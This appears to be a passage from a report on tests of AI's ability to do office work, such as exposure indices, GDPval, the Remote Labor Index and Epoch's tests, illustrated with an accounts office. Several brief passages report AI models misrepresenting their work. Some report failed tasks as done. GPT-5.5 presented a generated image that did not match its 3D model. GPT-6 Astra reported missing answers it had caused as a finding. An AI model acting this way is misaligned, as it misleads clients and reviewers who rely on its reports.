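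| Scale | At 0 | At 2 | At 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | What to do is obvious | A manual can guide, but the worker must use judgement | The worker creates new knowledge |
| Physical deployment | Entirely digital | Handling objects in a controlled setting | Moving and handling objects in real time |
| Regulation | No restriction | Professional standards require a credentialed person | Only a human can perform the act, such as sworn testimony |

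One exposure measure counts work up to level 2 on the cognitive scale as within AI's reach. Entirely digital work up to that level makes up 44.7% of American labour time, weighted by employment. Removing tasks restricted by professional standards or law leaves 40.2%.

Regulation therefore lowers the figure by only 4.5 percentage points, even though it covers 19.6% of labour time, because most regulated work is already physical or too complex for AI. The question is also lenient, because a rule counts as a barrier only if it stops a licensed worker from using AI. A doctor who uses AI to read a scan still makes the diagnosis. If the question were whether AI could replace the doctor, far more of the work would count as restricted. The estimate is also uncertain, since different models classified between 11% and 44% of the work in the same 18 occupations as restricted.

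The choice of cognitive level makes a much larger difference. If AI could reliably do only work with a complete written procedure (levels 0 and 1), the figure would fall from 40.2% to 16.2%. The models' ratings conflicted on the boundary between levels 1 and 2 for 18% of all units, more often than on any other cognitive boundary. Office work includes tasks on both sides of this boundary, with invoice coding mostly below it and supplier disputes mostly above it. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga call the whole 40.2% within current reach in their abstract, but a later timeline puts it about a year away.

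The physical scale largely reproduces the older scores. Knowing whether a task needs any contact with the physical world is enough to predict with 81% accuracy whether GPT-4 rated it unexposed in 2023, and adding regulation as a predictor doesn't improve the accuracy.

Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, reach a more restrictive result by accounting for the consequences of AI mistakes. Four open models rated O*NET's detailed work activities for technical feasibility, from 0 to 3, and for business risk, from 1 to 5. A fully feasible, low-risk activity scores 1. Risk of litigation (level 4) caps the score at 0.3, however capable the AI is, and risk of injury or death (level 5) sets it to zero. A task gets the score of its lowest-scoring activity, following O-ring theory. If matching an invoice scores 1, preparing the payment 0.7 and releasing the money 0.3, the task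 scores 0.3, whereas an average would give 0.67.

Only 41 of 923 occupations (4.4%) scored 0.6 or more, and 51.4% scored below 0.3. These are shares of occupations, not workers. Several clerical jobs still score near the top, including typists (0.68), data entry keyers (0.65) and receptionists (0.64), because mistakes in such work are usually easy to correct. Adding liability to the measure therefore lowers the economy-wide estimate much more than it lowers the scores for routine office work.

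Gao and Huang set the caps by rules of thumb and have not yet checked them against insurance or legal data. The ranking hardly changed when they tried looser and stricter caps (correlations above 0.98). This supports the ranking but not the 4.4% figure, which depends on the caps, the lowest-activity rule and the 0.6 cut-off. Real firms may also be more cautious than the AI ratings imply. On the most contested of the 100 activities that 31 experts rated, specialists in risk and management rated the risk 0.35 points higher than the AI raters did. Gao and Huang did not adjust the scores for this difference.

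The gap between 40.2% of labour time and 4.4% of occupations arises mostly because the two studies measure different things. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga ask where AI could save a worker half her time, while Gao and Huang ask where it could do the work without her.

### Rating a description of the work

All these methods rate a description of a task, without testing the AI on real work such as processing an invoice. A description of reconciling accounts leaves out whether the statement arrives as a file or on paper, so a tidy office and a chaotic one get the same score.

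Guessing how much time AI would save is difficult even for people who know the work. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga cite an experiment by Becker and colleagues (2025) in which 16 experienced programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster. They were 19% slower with it, but afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved since, but a model that rates a bookkeeping task has to make the same kind of guess about a job it doesn't do.

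Usage records can partly check the scores. Of 1,288 tasks with recorded Claude use, 304 (24%) are classed as unexposed in Mouchel and colleagues' calibrated index. One is critical care nurses' documentation of patients' medical histories. These ratings aren't necessarily wrong, because people may use AI for a task without halving the time it takes. Mouchel and colleagues didn't have people with experience in the occupations confirm the ratings.

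The scores are best at separating desk work from physical work. In pairs of one physical and one non-physical task, the new versions scored the non-physical task higher 87% to 92% of the time, compared with 82% for the benchmark. The scores are much weaker within desk work. Among tasks that the benchmark rated as exposed, Mouchel and colleagues tested whether the scores were higher for those with recorded Claude use than for those without. The benchmark ranked such pairs correctly 54% of the time, where chance would give 50%, and the new versions did so 64% to 67% of the time. The scores are therefore a weak guide to which tasks AI will do in an accounts office, where nearly all the tasks are desk work.

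## Tests of AI on single office tasks

The most direct way to find out whether AI can do a task is to give it the task and have someone who does that work for a living judge the result. Researchers have now done this for thousands of office tasks. The judge reads an actual letter, report or spreadsheet rather than a description of the task. But the tests cover only work that can be set as a test, and researchers give the AI information that a clerk would have to find.

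### Sixty thousand ratings by workers

The largest such test is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from MIT's FutureTech research group. The researchers first used GPT-4 to screen O*NET's 18,786 tasks. It picked out 11,768 on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time, a much lower threshold than the 50% that Eloundou and colleagues used. The researchers then collected more than 60,000 ratings of AI answers to 6,648 O*NET tasks.

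GPT-5 then turned each task into specific assignments, called instances. Each instance was a realistic case of about 150 words that contained everything needed to solve it and asked for a written answer. For each of the 12,078 instances in the results, five models from a pool of 41 each wrote an answer of up to 700 words. The models in the pool were released between June 2023 and August 2025.

The judges were Americans recruited online who had at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each judge confirmed that the instance was realistic and typical of the task, then rated all five answers from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would probably see the work. The judges were not told that AI had written the answers.

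| Score | Meaning | Answers at this level or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Needs substantial or complete rework | 100% |
| 4–6 | Useful after a person edits it | Not reported |
| 7 | Usable without edits, minimally sufficient | 60% |
| 8 | Usable without edits, as good as an average worker's | 49.7% |
| 9 | Usable without edits, better than an average worker's | 27% |

A score of 7 or more is close to human level on a task, since a manager would accept the work without changes. The table also shows how much the pass rate rises if office work only has to be acceptable. AI would pass 27% of the time if every answer had to beat the average worker's, and more than twice as often if answers only had to be "minimally sufficient". But only about 10% of answers scored exactly 7, so an employer who already accepts average work gains little by lowering the standard further.

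### Longer tasks and newer models

Success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. According to the fitted curve, models produced a usable answer on about 68% of ten-minute tasks, 63% of one-hour tasks and 57% of ten-hour tasks. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a "rising tide". The alternative is "crashing waves", in which AI goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on one narrow band of tasks after another. METR, a non-profit that tests AI on software and research tasks, found that success fell much more steeply with task length.

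AI's success rate falls only slightly as tasks get longer, so AI fails on short tasks nearly as often as on long ones. Throughout the period, the best models reached 80% success only on tasks that take a person about five minutes or less.

The curve may also look flatter than it should. Judges estimated how long each task takes, and a tenth of the estimates were 25 hours or more, yet every task had a 150-word brief and a 700-word answer. Much of a 25-hour task is probably gathering the information that the brief supplies. Mertens and colleagues calculate that judges would have to misjudge durations by a factor of about 5.5 to explain the gap with METR's results, and they consider an error that large implausible. That is a fair answer if the errors are random. But if gathering information takes up nine tenths of a long task, supplying it in the brief makes the estimate ten times too long.

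On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best available models succeeded about 60% of the time in mid-2024 and just over 70% by late 2025. Across tasks of all lengths, success rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, and the failure rate was on course to halve every 2.2 to 2.8 years. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks. Larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks.

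The same progress sounds more dramatic when stated as the length of task that AI can do at a given success rate, which doubled every 2.7 months. But success falls so slowly as tasks get longer that a small rise in the success rate corresponds to a huge increase in length, so Mertens and colleagues prefer to use the success rate.

If the trend continues, they project that by 2030 the best models will produce minimally sufficient work on 88% to 97% of these tasks, depending on task length. The projection is 85% to 96% for work of average-worker quality and 78% to 91% for work of superior quality. They treat these figures as an upper bound, because growth in computing power may slow.

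### Office work compared with other work

The results differ by job family, the broad occupational groups in O*NET.

| Job family | Answers usable without edits | Average length of task |
|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Sales | 62.6% | 4.8 hours |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 hours |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |

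AI did better on office support tasks, which include the work of bookkeeping clerks, than on tasks from the other job families that consist mainly of desk work. The office support tasks were shorter, but length explains little of the difference, since a tenfold increase in length lowered success in office support by only about 3.5 points. AI did worse in business and financial operations, the family that includes accountants. The OECD's measure of capability gaps gave a similar ranking.

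These percentages are averages over all 41 models, including weak ones from 2023, so they are a better guide to how office work compares with other work than to what a current model can do. The highest figure, 69.0%, is for installation, maintenance and repair. The test covers only the written part of those jobs, and AI is good at writing up repairs.

### Against a professional's work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) compares AI's work with a professional's instead of rating it on a scale. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. The occupations come from the nine sectors that contribute most to American output, and at least 60% of each occupation's tasks are digital. They include order clerks, customer service representatives, medical secretaries and accountants, but not bookkeeping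 clerks. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours. The AI may receive a dozen files and have to return a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a formatted document.

The published results come from a public subset of 220 tasks. Another professional in the same occupation read the request, compared two unlabelled pieces of work, one by AI and one by a person, and chose the better one or called a tie. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that graders could sometimes guess the author from the style, since Claude tended to write in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

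When OpenAI released the GDPval test in September 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Graders judged its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. In a poster for the 2026 ICLR conference that updated *GDPval* by Patwardhan and colleagues, the best model scored about 74%. By April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%.

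Ties count in the AI's favour, so an AI that did equally good work would score somewhat above 50%. If two people did equally good work and graders called a fifth of the comparisons a tie, each person would win or tie 60% of the time. A score of 84.9% is well above what ties could explain.

Progress on GDPval has been much faster than the MIT group measured. The share of comparisons that the best AI lost fell from 52.4% to 15.1% in seven months, nearly halving twice, while the MIT projection assumes that failures take more than two years to halve. The two tests differ a good deal, because GDPval gives models files and tools, and the MIT group tested written answers from models no newer than August 2025. Some of the gain may also come from training on similar tasks, since the 220 GDPval tasks have been public since 2025. Even so, the GDPval results make it hard to regard the 2030 projection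 as an upper bound.

### What winning and losing mean

GPT-5's work was often usable even when graders preferred the work of a professional with 14 years' experience. Patwardhan and colleagues had other professionals look again at the tasks that GPT-5 lost, and they most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the person's. In 23% of ratings the second grader thought the AI's work was better, which fits the finding that two graders agree only 71% of the time. About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

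GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%, so it lost at most 61% of the comparisons. Roughly 18% of its work was therefore unfit for use, and about 2% would have been dangerous. If the same proportion of GPT-5.5's losses were unfit for use, they would make up about 4% of its work. Nobody graded the professionals' losing work in the same way, so it is unclear how much better a person would do.

A win shows only that one grader preferred the AI's work to one person's, and both may have contained errors. Presentation also affected the early scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) lists Claude Opus 4.1's win rate as 14% for plain text, 45% for Excel files and 48% for PowerPoint slides. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that plain-text tasks come from different occupations, so formatting is only part of the explanation. But when they prompted GPT-5 to check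 its layouts and render its pages as images, its win rate rose by five percentage points.

Graders cited factual errors as a reason for preferring the person's work for only 2% to 3% of the AI's samples. They complained far more often that the AI had not followed instructions. An accounts office would give factual errors more weight, because a reviewer who spends one hour checking seven hours' work will notice a missing chart but can miss a wrong total.

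Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a professional could save by trying the AI once and doing the task by hand if the result fell short. A task took a person 404 minutes on average, and reviewing the AI's version took 109 minutes. On these figures, GPT-4o would have slowed the professional down, and GPT-5 would have made the work 1.12 times as fast. The same calculation with GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% gives a speedup of about 2.3 times. A model that never lost would give at most 3.6 times, because the review would still take 109 minutes, so from here on shortening the review would save more time than improving the model.

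GDPval scores also help a little in predicting where firms will use new models. OpenAI's economists reported in December 2026 that business departments where GPT-5.6 improved more on GDPval tended to increase their use of the strongest models faster. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), which accounts for about 12% of the variation in growth.

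### Models ranked against each other

Most of the recent GDPval figures come from a different test that uses the same tasks. Artificial Analysis, an independent company that compares AI models, runs the public tasks with its own software, which lets a model run programs and browse the web. An AI grader then compares two models' work at a time, with the models' names hidden, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*.

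The result is an Elo rating, as in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* fixes one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. On the usual Elo scale, Claude's 266-point lead over DeepSeek means that the grader would prefer Claude's work about 82% of the time. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the top three are too close to separate.

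This ranking includes no human work, so a rating of 1,866 doesn't show whether a client would accept the result. It can be compared with the older figures only indirectly. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July table for that model's launch, lists GDPval-AA ratings of 1,748 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,494 for GPT-5.5. That gap means the grader would choose the newer model's work about 81% of the time, and GPT-5.5 had already matched or beaten professionals in 84.9% of comparisons. The newest models would probably score higher still against people, but the ratings don't show by how much.

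An AI grader is cheaper than a professional but somewhat less dependable. Patwardhan and colleagues' AI grader agreed with human graders 66% of the time, while two human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. AI graders also tend to overrate AI work, which distorts comparisons between AI and people more than comparisons between AI models.

### Spreadsheets and business records

Artificial Analysis tested whether AI can operate the programs that clerks use all day, which neither GDPval nor the MIT test measures. The test had 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The AI saw only screenshots and worked with clicks and keystrokes. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (December 2026), GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%. The company tried several ways of making the tasks harder and found none that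 was fair and still separated the best models. When models could use code instead of the browser, they scored about two points higher at a half to a third of the cost.

The leading models have largely mastered the mechanics of office software. Their remaining failures matter for bookkeeping because most came from misreading a value on the screen, and the AI usually reported the work as done anyway. A supervisor looking at the sheet is unlikely to notice a wrong figure in the right cell, and a budget can't be checked against a bank statement.

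Work that moves records between programs is harder. Zapier, a company whose software connects other firms' applications, built AutomationBench, which tests AI on workflows across simulated business applications. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version and reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 69%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60%.

In OpenAI's table from July, the same GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1% on AutomationBench. The difference is probably due to partial credit. Artificial Analysis measures the share of each task's objectives that the AI completes without breaking a rule. If a task is to update a supplier's address, send a confirmation and log the change, an AI that forgets to log the change earns two thirds of the credit under this method and none under one that counts only finished tasks. The stricter count is the relevant one for an office that wants the AI to work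 unsupervised.

### Screened tasks

All of these tests leave out tasks that don't fit their format. GPT-4 rejected 37% of O*NET's tasks before the MIT test began, so the 60% success rate applies only to the remaining 63%. If the rejected tasks count as failures, the success rate over the whole database falls to about 38%. Many tasks that passed the screen also have a physical or personal side, so the written instances cover only part of each task.

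GDPval selects tasks more narrowly, excluding those that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge, personal information, a firm's own software or communication between people. Each exclusion rules out some of the accounts office's work. Supplier records contain names and bank details, the ledger may run on specialised software, and a dispute is mostly communication. GDPval best represents report drafting, which takes up 15% of the office's hours.

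Selecting suitable tasks doesn't make a test's results wrong. The argument for automating office work task by task depends only on the tasks that AI can do, and testing suitable tasks is the right way to find them. But the success rate on those tasks can't be applied to all of an office's hours, because the tests didn't sample the whole week's work.

### Complete briefs

The tests also give the AI the context for each task. Each MIT instance had to contain everything the AI needed, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes GDPval's tasks as "well-specified". Clerks rarely get such complete requests, and they fill the gaps with what they know about the firm.

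Patwardhan and colleagues tested GPT-5 on GDPval prompts cut to 42% of their original length. The short versions omitted details such as where to find the data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

Newer models are better at gathering context, but this is still where they lose marks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tests models on the work of Epoch AI's own staff, which requires the AI to gather its own context, and reports that the best models scored 65% on average. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, built *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work that uses 50 simulated client files with incomplete instructions and conflicting records.

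In one of Surge's cases, an AI agent gave a correct but incomplete answer. A client, Anna, had moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. The agent replied that either date met the residence rule for a tax break worth up to $250,000. A grader who checked only the question she asked would have given this answer full marks, but it didn't mention that she would stop meeting the rule around the end of August 2027, which would matter a great deal if the sale fell through and she had to start again.

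### Average-worker quality, half the time

In the MIT study, AI answers reached average-worker quality 49.7% of the time, which does not mean that AI is half as good as a person. If workers' output were spread evenly around the average, about half of it would also fall short, so the AI would look much like a typical worker. The judges rated only AI answers, so the study has no human score to compare with.

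For unattended use, the important difference is at the bottom of the scale, where 40 percent of the answers needed editing or redoing. An employer would soon notice a clerk who handed in that much unusable work. A clerk who was stuck would also usually ask for help, whereas the AI gives its bad answers in the same tone as its good ones.

Whether an office can live with that depends on what a mistake costs. In the accounts office, an invoice costs $5 to process by hand and $0.20 by AI. If nobody checks the AI's work, it is cheaper than a clerk only when

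failure rate × cost of a mistake < $4.80

The table applies this to the office's 720 invoices a week, using success rates from the MIT study. Nobody has measured these rates for invoices, so they are only for illustration.

| Success rate | Where the rate comes from | Wrong invoices a week | Most a mistake can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Average-worker quality, all models | 360 | $9.60 |
| 60% | Minimally sufficient, all models | 288 | $12 |
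| 70% | Best models, late 2025 | 216 | $16 |
| 88% | Low end of the 2030 projection | 86 | $40 |
| 97% | High end of the 2030 projection | 22 | $160 |

If clerks get one invoice in a hundred wrong, the last limit rises from $160 to $240, but the others barely change. At success rates of 50% to 70%, unattended AI makes sense only where mistakes cost almost nothing, such as sorting emails into folders or drafting notes someone will read anyway. Paying the wrong supplier costs far more than $16. AI can still save an office time at these rates, but only as augmentation or with a person checking its work.

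An average success rate also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. An AI that succeeds on 60% of invoices might fail at random, or it might always succeed with some suppliers' invoices and always fail with the rest. If the failures are random, a clerk has to check every invoice, but if they follow a pattern, the office can fully automate the suppliers the AI handles reliably and send the others to a clerk. The MIT study can't distinguish these cases, because each model answered each instance once. In its browser test, Artificial Analysis found that the weaker models failed consistently when they repeated a task, which is some evidence for a pattern.

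An office can test how reliably an AI codes invoices by using past invoices whose correct codes it already knows. One correct answer is weak evidence, because an AI that succeeds only one time in twenty will sometimes get the first invoice right. If the AI codes a hundred randomly chosen invoices from one supplier without a mistake, the office can be about 95% confident that the failure rate for that supplier is below 3%, as long as the supplier's invoices stay the same.

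## Tests of AI on whole assignments

An assignment such as closing the month's books combines several tasks, and an AI that does most of them well can still produce a useless result. Some researchers therefore give AI an entire assignment, with the client's brief and files, and assess whether the client would accept the work. Scores on these tests started far below those on single tasks but have risen quickly.

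### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that freelancers had done on Upwork. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, built it with Scale Labs, the research arm of a company that supplies AI training data. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 freelancers contributed, and the researchers kept only projects that were complete and of professional quality. Each project comes with the brief, the input files, the professional's finished work, and a record of how long the project took and what it cost. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the means to 28.9 hours and $633.

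Reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether it satisfies the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. Three reviewers vote on each project, and the share of projects that pass is called the automation rate. Scale Labs reports that reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they agreed on which work was good enough. Early agents passed at most 3% of projects, and two reviewers who each approved a random 3% would also agree 94% of the time.

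| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, the best agent at launch in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5, summer 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The results for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The three newest results come from Anthropic's launch comparison for Fable 5.2, which Hinchcliffe (2026) reports in *The Looming Labor Cliff*. The best score has doubled about every three months, but this can't continue for much longer because two more doublings would take it past 100%.

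Some of the rise probably comes from giving the AI more resources. Early agents could spend up to $30 per project. By summer 2026, each had up to 24 hours, a desktop computer with over 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety also added a critic, a separate AI agent that inspects the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. The Center found this useful because agents tend to overrate their own output.

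The rise also looks more sudden than the underlying improvement may have been, because mistakes compound from step to step. Suppose every project had ten steps, each with the same independent chance of success. An automation rate of 2.5% would then mean that the AI got each step right 69% of the time, a rate of 15.8% would mean 83%, and a rate of 41.3% would mean 92%. To finish 95% of such projects, the AI would have to get each step right 99.5% of the time. Real projects are less regular, but a moderate improvement on each step can still multiply the number of finished projects.

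### What an attempt may cost

When AI codes an invoice for twenty cents, its price hardly matters, but it can matter a good deal on a whole project. A client could let AI try first, check the result, and hire a freelancer if it fails. By the cost rule used for single office tasks, this saves money when

AI cost + checking cost < success rate × the freelancer's price

The table applies this to the median and the average project, assuming that AI succeeds as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones.

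| Success rate | Most the AI and the check can cost: $200 project | Most they can cost: $633 project |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $5 | $16 |
| 8.3% | $17 | $53 |
| 15.8% | $32 | $100 |
| 41.3% | $83 | $261 |

Fable 5's $150 limit was a maximum, not its average spending, but a client who spent that much on every $200 project would lose money. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the method could save money if the AI costs well under $83 per project and the client can judge the work in about an hour.

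Scale Labs also publishes a measure of cost savings, which makes the AI look better than this calculation does because it counts a failed project as saving nothing. A real client would have paid for the failed attempt and for the time it took to reject it.

Spending more doesn't reliably produce a better result. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 a task at one setting on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of changes to software. At its highest setting, it cost $44.70 a task and scored lower than at a cheaper setting.

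### How far the projects are from office routine

Most of the index has little to do with clerical work. It includes 3D models, architectural drawings, graphic design, video, animation and audio, along with some data analysis and web applications. In one project, the client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. In another, the freelancer turns a voice recording into a one-minute cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company.

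Scale Labs found that 46% of the early agents' failures involved amateurish work, such as childlike drawings. In 36%, the work was incomplete, for example because a video stopped early, and in 18%, files were corrupt, empty or in the wrong format. In 15%, the parts didn't match, such as when a house's design changed from one view to the next. Some work failed for more than one reason. Missing files and contradictory documents would also be a problem in an accounts office, though childlike drawings would not.

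The early successes included sound effects, logos and advertisements, but also report writing and data retrieval, which are ordinary office tasks. These successes and GPT-5.5's results both suggest that the overall rate understates what AI can do with documents. GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval, whose tasks often produce a spreadsheet or report, but did so on only 6.3% of the freelance projects. Most of this gap probably comes from the kinds of work involved, since the projects are only somewhat longer than GDPval's tasks and a few extra hours are unlikely to account for it.

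In another respect the index is easier than office work. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out every project that needs direct contact with a client, such as customer service or tutoring, so it includes nothing like the accounts office's disputes.

Nobody can therefore convert the automation rate into a share of office work or of jobs. Hinchcliffe, who expects a severe shock to employment, warns that his own headline figure of 41.3% of projects does not mean 41.3% of the world's jobs.

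### An AI judge that was too generous

Having three people inspect every project is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge instead. The judge inspected both sets of files as a client would and decided whether to accept the AI's version. The researchers set its pass mark so that it accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier models, as the human inspectors had. They then used it to judge two newer models.

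| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, combined | 3.3% | About 3% | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

Even if the judge recognised every acceptable project from GPT-5.5, people had rejected about two thirds of the work it passed.

The Center for AI Safety attributes this to the difficulty of the judging. A judge has to open a 3D model or a video project in professional software and use it competently, which is what current agents do worst. For example, one client wanted photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 produced a crude model without textures, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a different-looking room. Anyone who opened the model could see that the picture didn't match it, but a judge that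 can't reliably use the software will probably go by the picture.

The researchers' method of setting the pass mark also left room for error, because it fixed how many of the earlier projects would pass without ensuring that the right ones did. The newer models' work probably looked more finished without being acceptable, and a judge influenced by appearance would pass much more of it.

The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so the inflation is less of a problem for rankings such as those Artificial Analysis publishes.

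An office could spend less on checking an AI's work by having a second AI check it. The critic in the Remote Labor Index shows that this can improve the work before anyone sees it, but the judge shows that AI can't yet replace the person who accepts the work, at least where a proper check requires specialised software. For example, if an AI types the bank's closing balance into a reconciliation instead of calculating it from the ledger, the totals will agree, and a second AI that reads only the summary will approve it.

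### One organisation's own work

Staff at Epoch AI have tested models on tasks from their own jobs. Anson Ho, a researcher there, proposed choosing tasks that people do regularly and checking from time to time how much AI has improved at them. He tried this on his own job in February 2026, and the AI failed every task. His colleagues then extended the idea to other work at Epoch, including graphic design and planning research projects, and called the collection the Epoch Automation Reports.

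Hong and colleagues grade the AI by the standards Epoch applies to its employees, using a list of requirements for each task. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the AI. In October 2026, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of their work if a person had submitted it.

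The AI did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended work or tasks that required it to pick up a pattern from examples. When Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many samples of its house style and asked for a graphic, the model produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while a designer given the same task made a simple one.

GPT-6 Astra made a more worrying mistake when it ran a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It limited the length of their answers too tightly, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. Every number in such a report could be correct, so a reader would have to know how the experiment was set up to see that the conclusion was wrong. Similarly, an accountant has to know that a supplier changed its billing date to see why last month's spending appears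 to have halved.

In November, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models, including newer ones from both companies. None met the standard for an employee. OpenAI had advertised its new models as "a new standard for professional work" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

This result is less discouraging than it sounds because Epoch, unusually, has begun removing tasks that AI can do. It has removed one so far, a basic chart-making task, because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and staff now partly automate that step. If researchers drop each task once AI has mastered it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that AI fails, so the number of tasks removed is a better sign of progress than the average score.

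Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over a task once AI reaches 100%, but their example suggests that the threshold is lower. Fable 5.1 gets the chart right most but not all of the time, and Epoch automated it anyway, presumably because a bad chart is easy to spot and quick to redo. Meeting 65% of the requirements is different from succeeding 65% of the time, however, because it can mean that every attempt is only two-thirds right and somebody has to find and fix the rest each time.

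Staff at Epoch, a small research institute, write, program and analyse data, so their tasks resemble a consultant's more than a bookkeeper's. They are also judging whether AI can do their own jobs. Even so, these tests are closer to daily work than the others, because the AI has to find its own context and the people who will use the result decide whether it is good enough.

### Operating a computer

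Clerks spend much of their day in programs that other software can't easily connect to, so an AI that replaces them has to use the screen, keyboard and mouse. The best models have almost mastered this in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. They do less well on OSWorld 2.0, a broader test of computer use.

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch page for the model, reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimated that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task and the older Sol about 75. Speed matters little if a clerk can start the task and do something else, but much more if the AI stops to ask questions or the clerk has to watch.

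Astra's 73% score includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, as scores on Artificial Analysis's version of AutomationBench do, so it doesn't mean that Astra completed 73% of the tasks. OpenAI ran only the part of OSWorld 2.0 that works without internet access, so the score doesn't cover online work such as downloading an accounts office's statements from the bank's website or its invoices from suppliers' portals.

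Progress on business software has still been fast. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, more than double GPT-5.6 Sol's score a few months earlier. Franzen reports that on a business automation test in Anthropic's November comparison, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%. At that level, an office that let the AI work unattended would have to fix about half the results.

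Agents' Last Exam, which OpenAI lists with its computer-use results, is a wider test of agents across the economy. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3%, Opus 5 55.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 53.6% and Fable 5 48.7%.

The research firm SemiAnalysis objects to how this test and GDPval choose their subjects. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that fields should not be selected by their share of the economy or by O*NET's categories, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields. Their own test has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading. This is a reasonable choice for following the most advanced models, but selecting by O*NET's categories is an advantage for studying office work because those categories include clerical jobs.

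Kan and colleagues also remark that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks. An accounts office that pays twenty cents to code an invoice has little reason to pay for a model that can design chips. As AI improves, the tests that attract the most attention may therefore become less informative about routine work.

### Time horizons and the length of an assignment

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. METR's tasks are largely software work, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers.

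To estimate a horizon, researchers give a model many tasks whose length they know, fit a curve to its successes and failures, and find the length at which the curve crosses 50%. In its simplest form the curve is

odds of success = (time horizon ÷ task length) raised to the power of the slope

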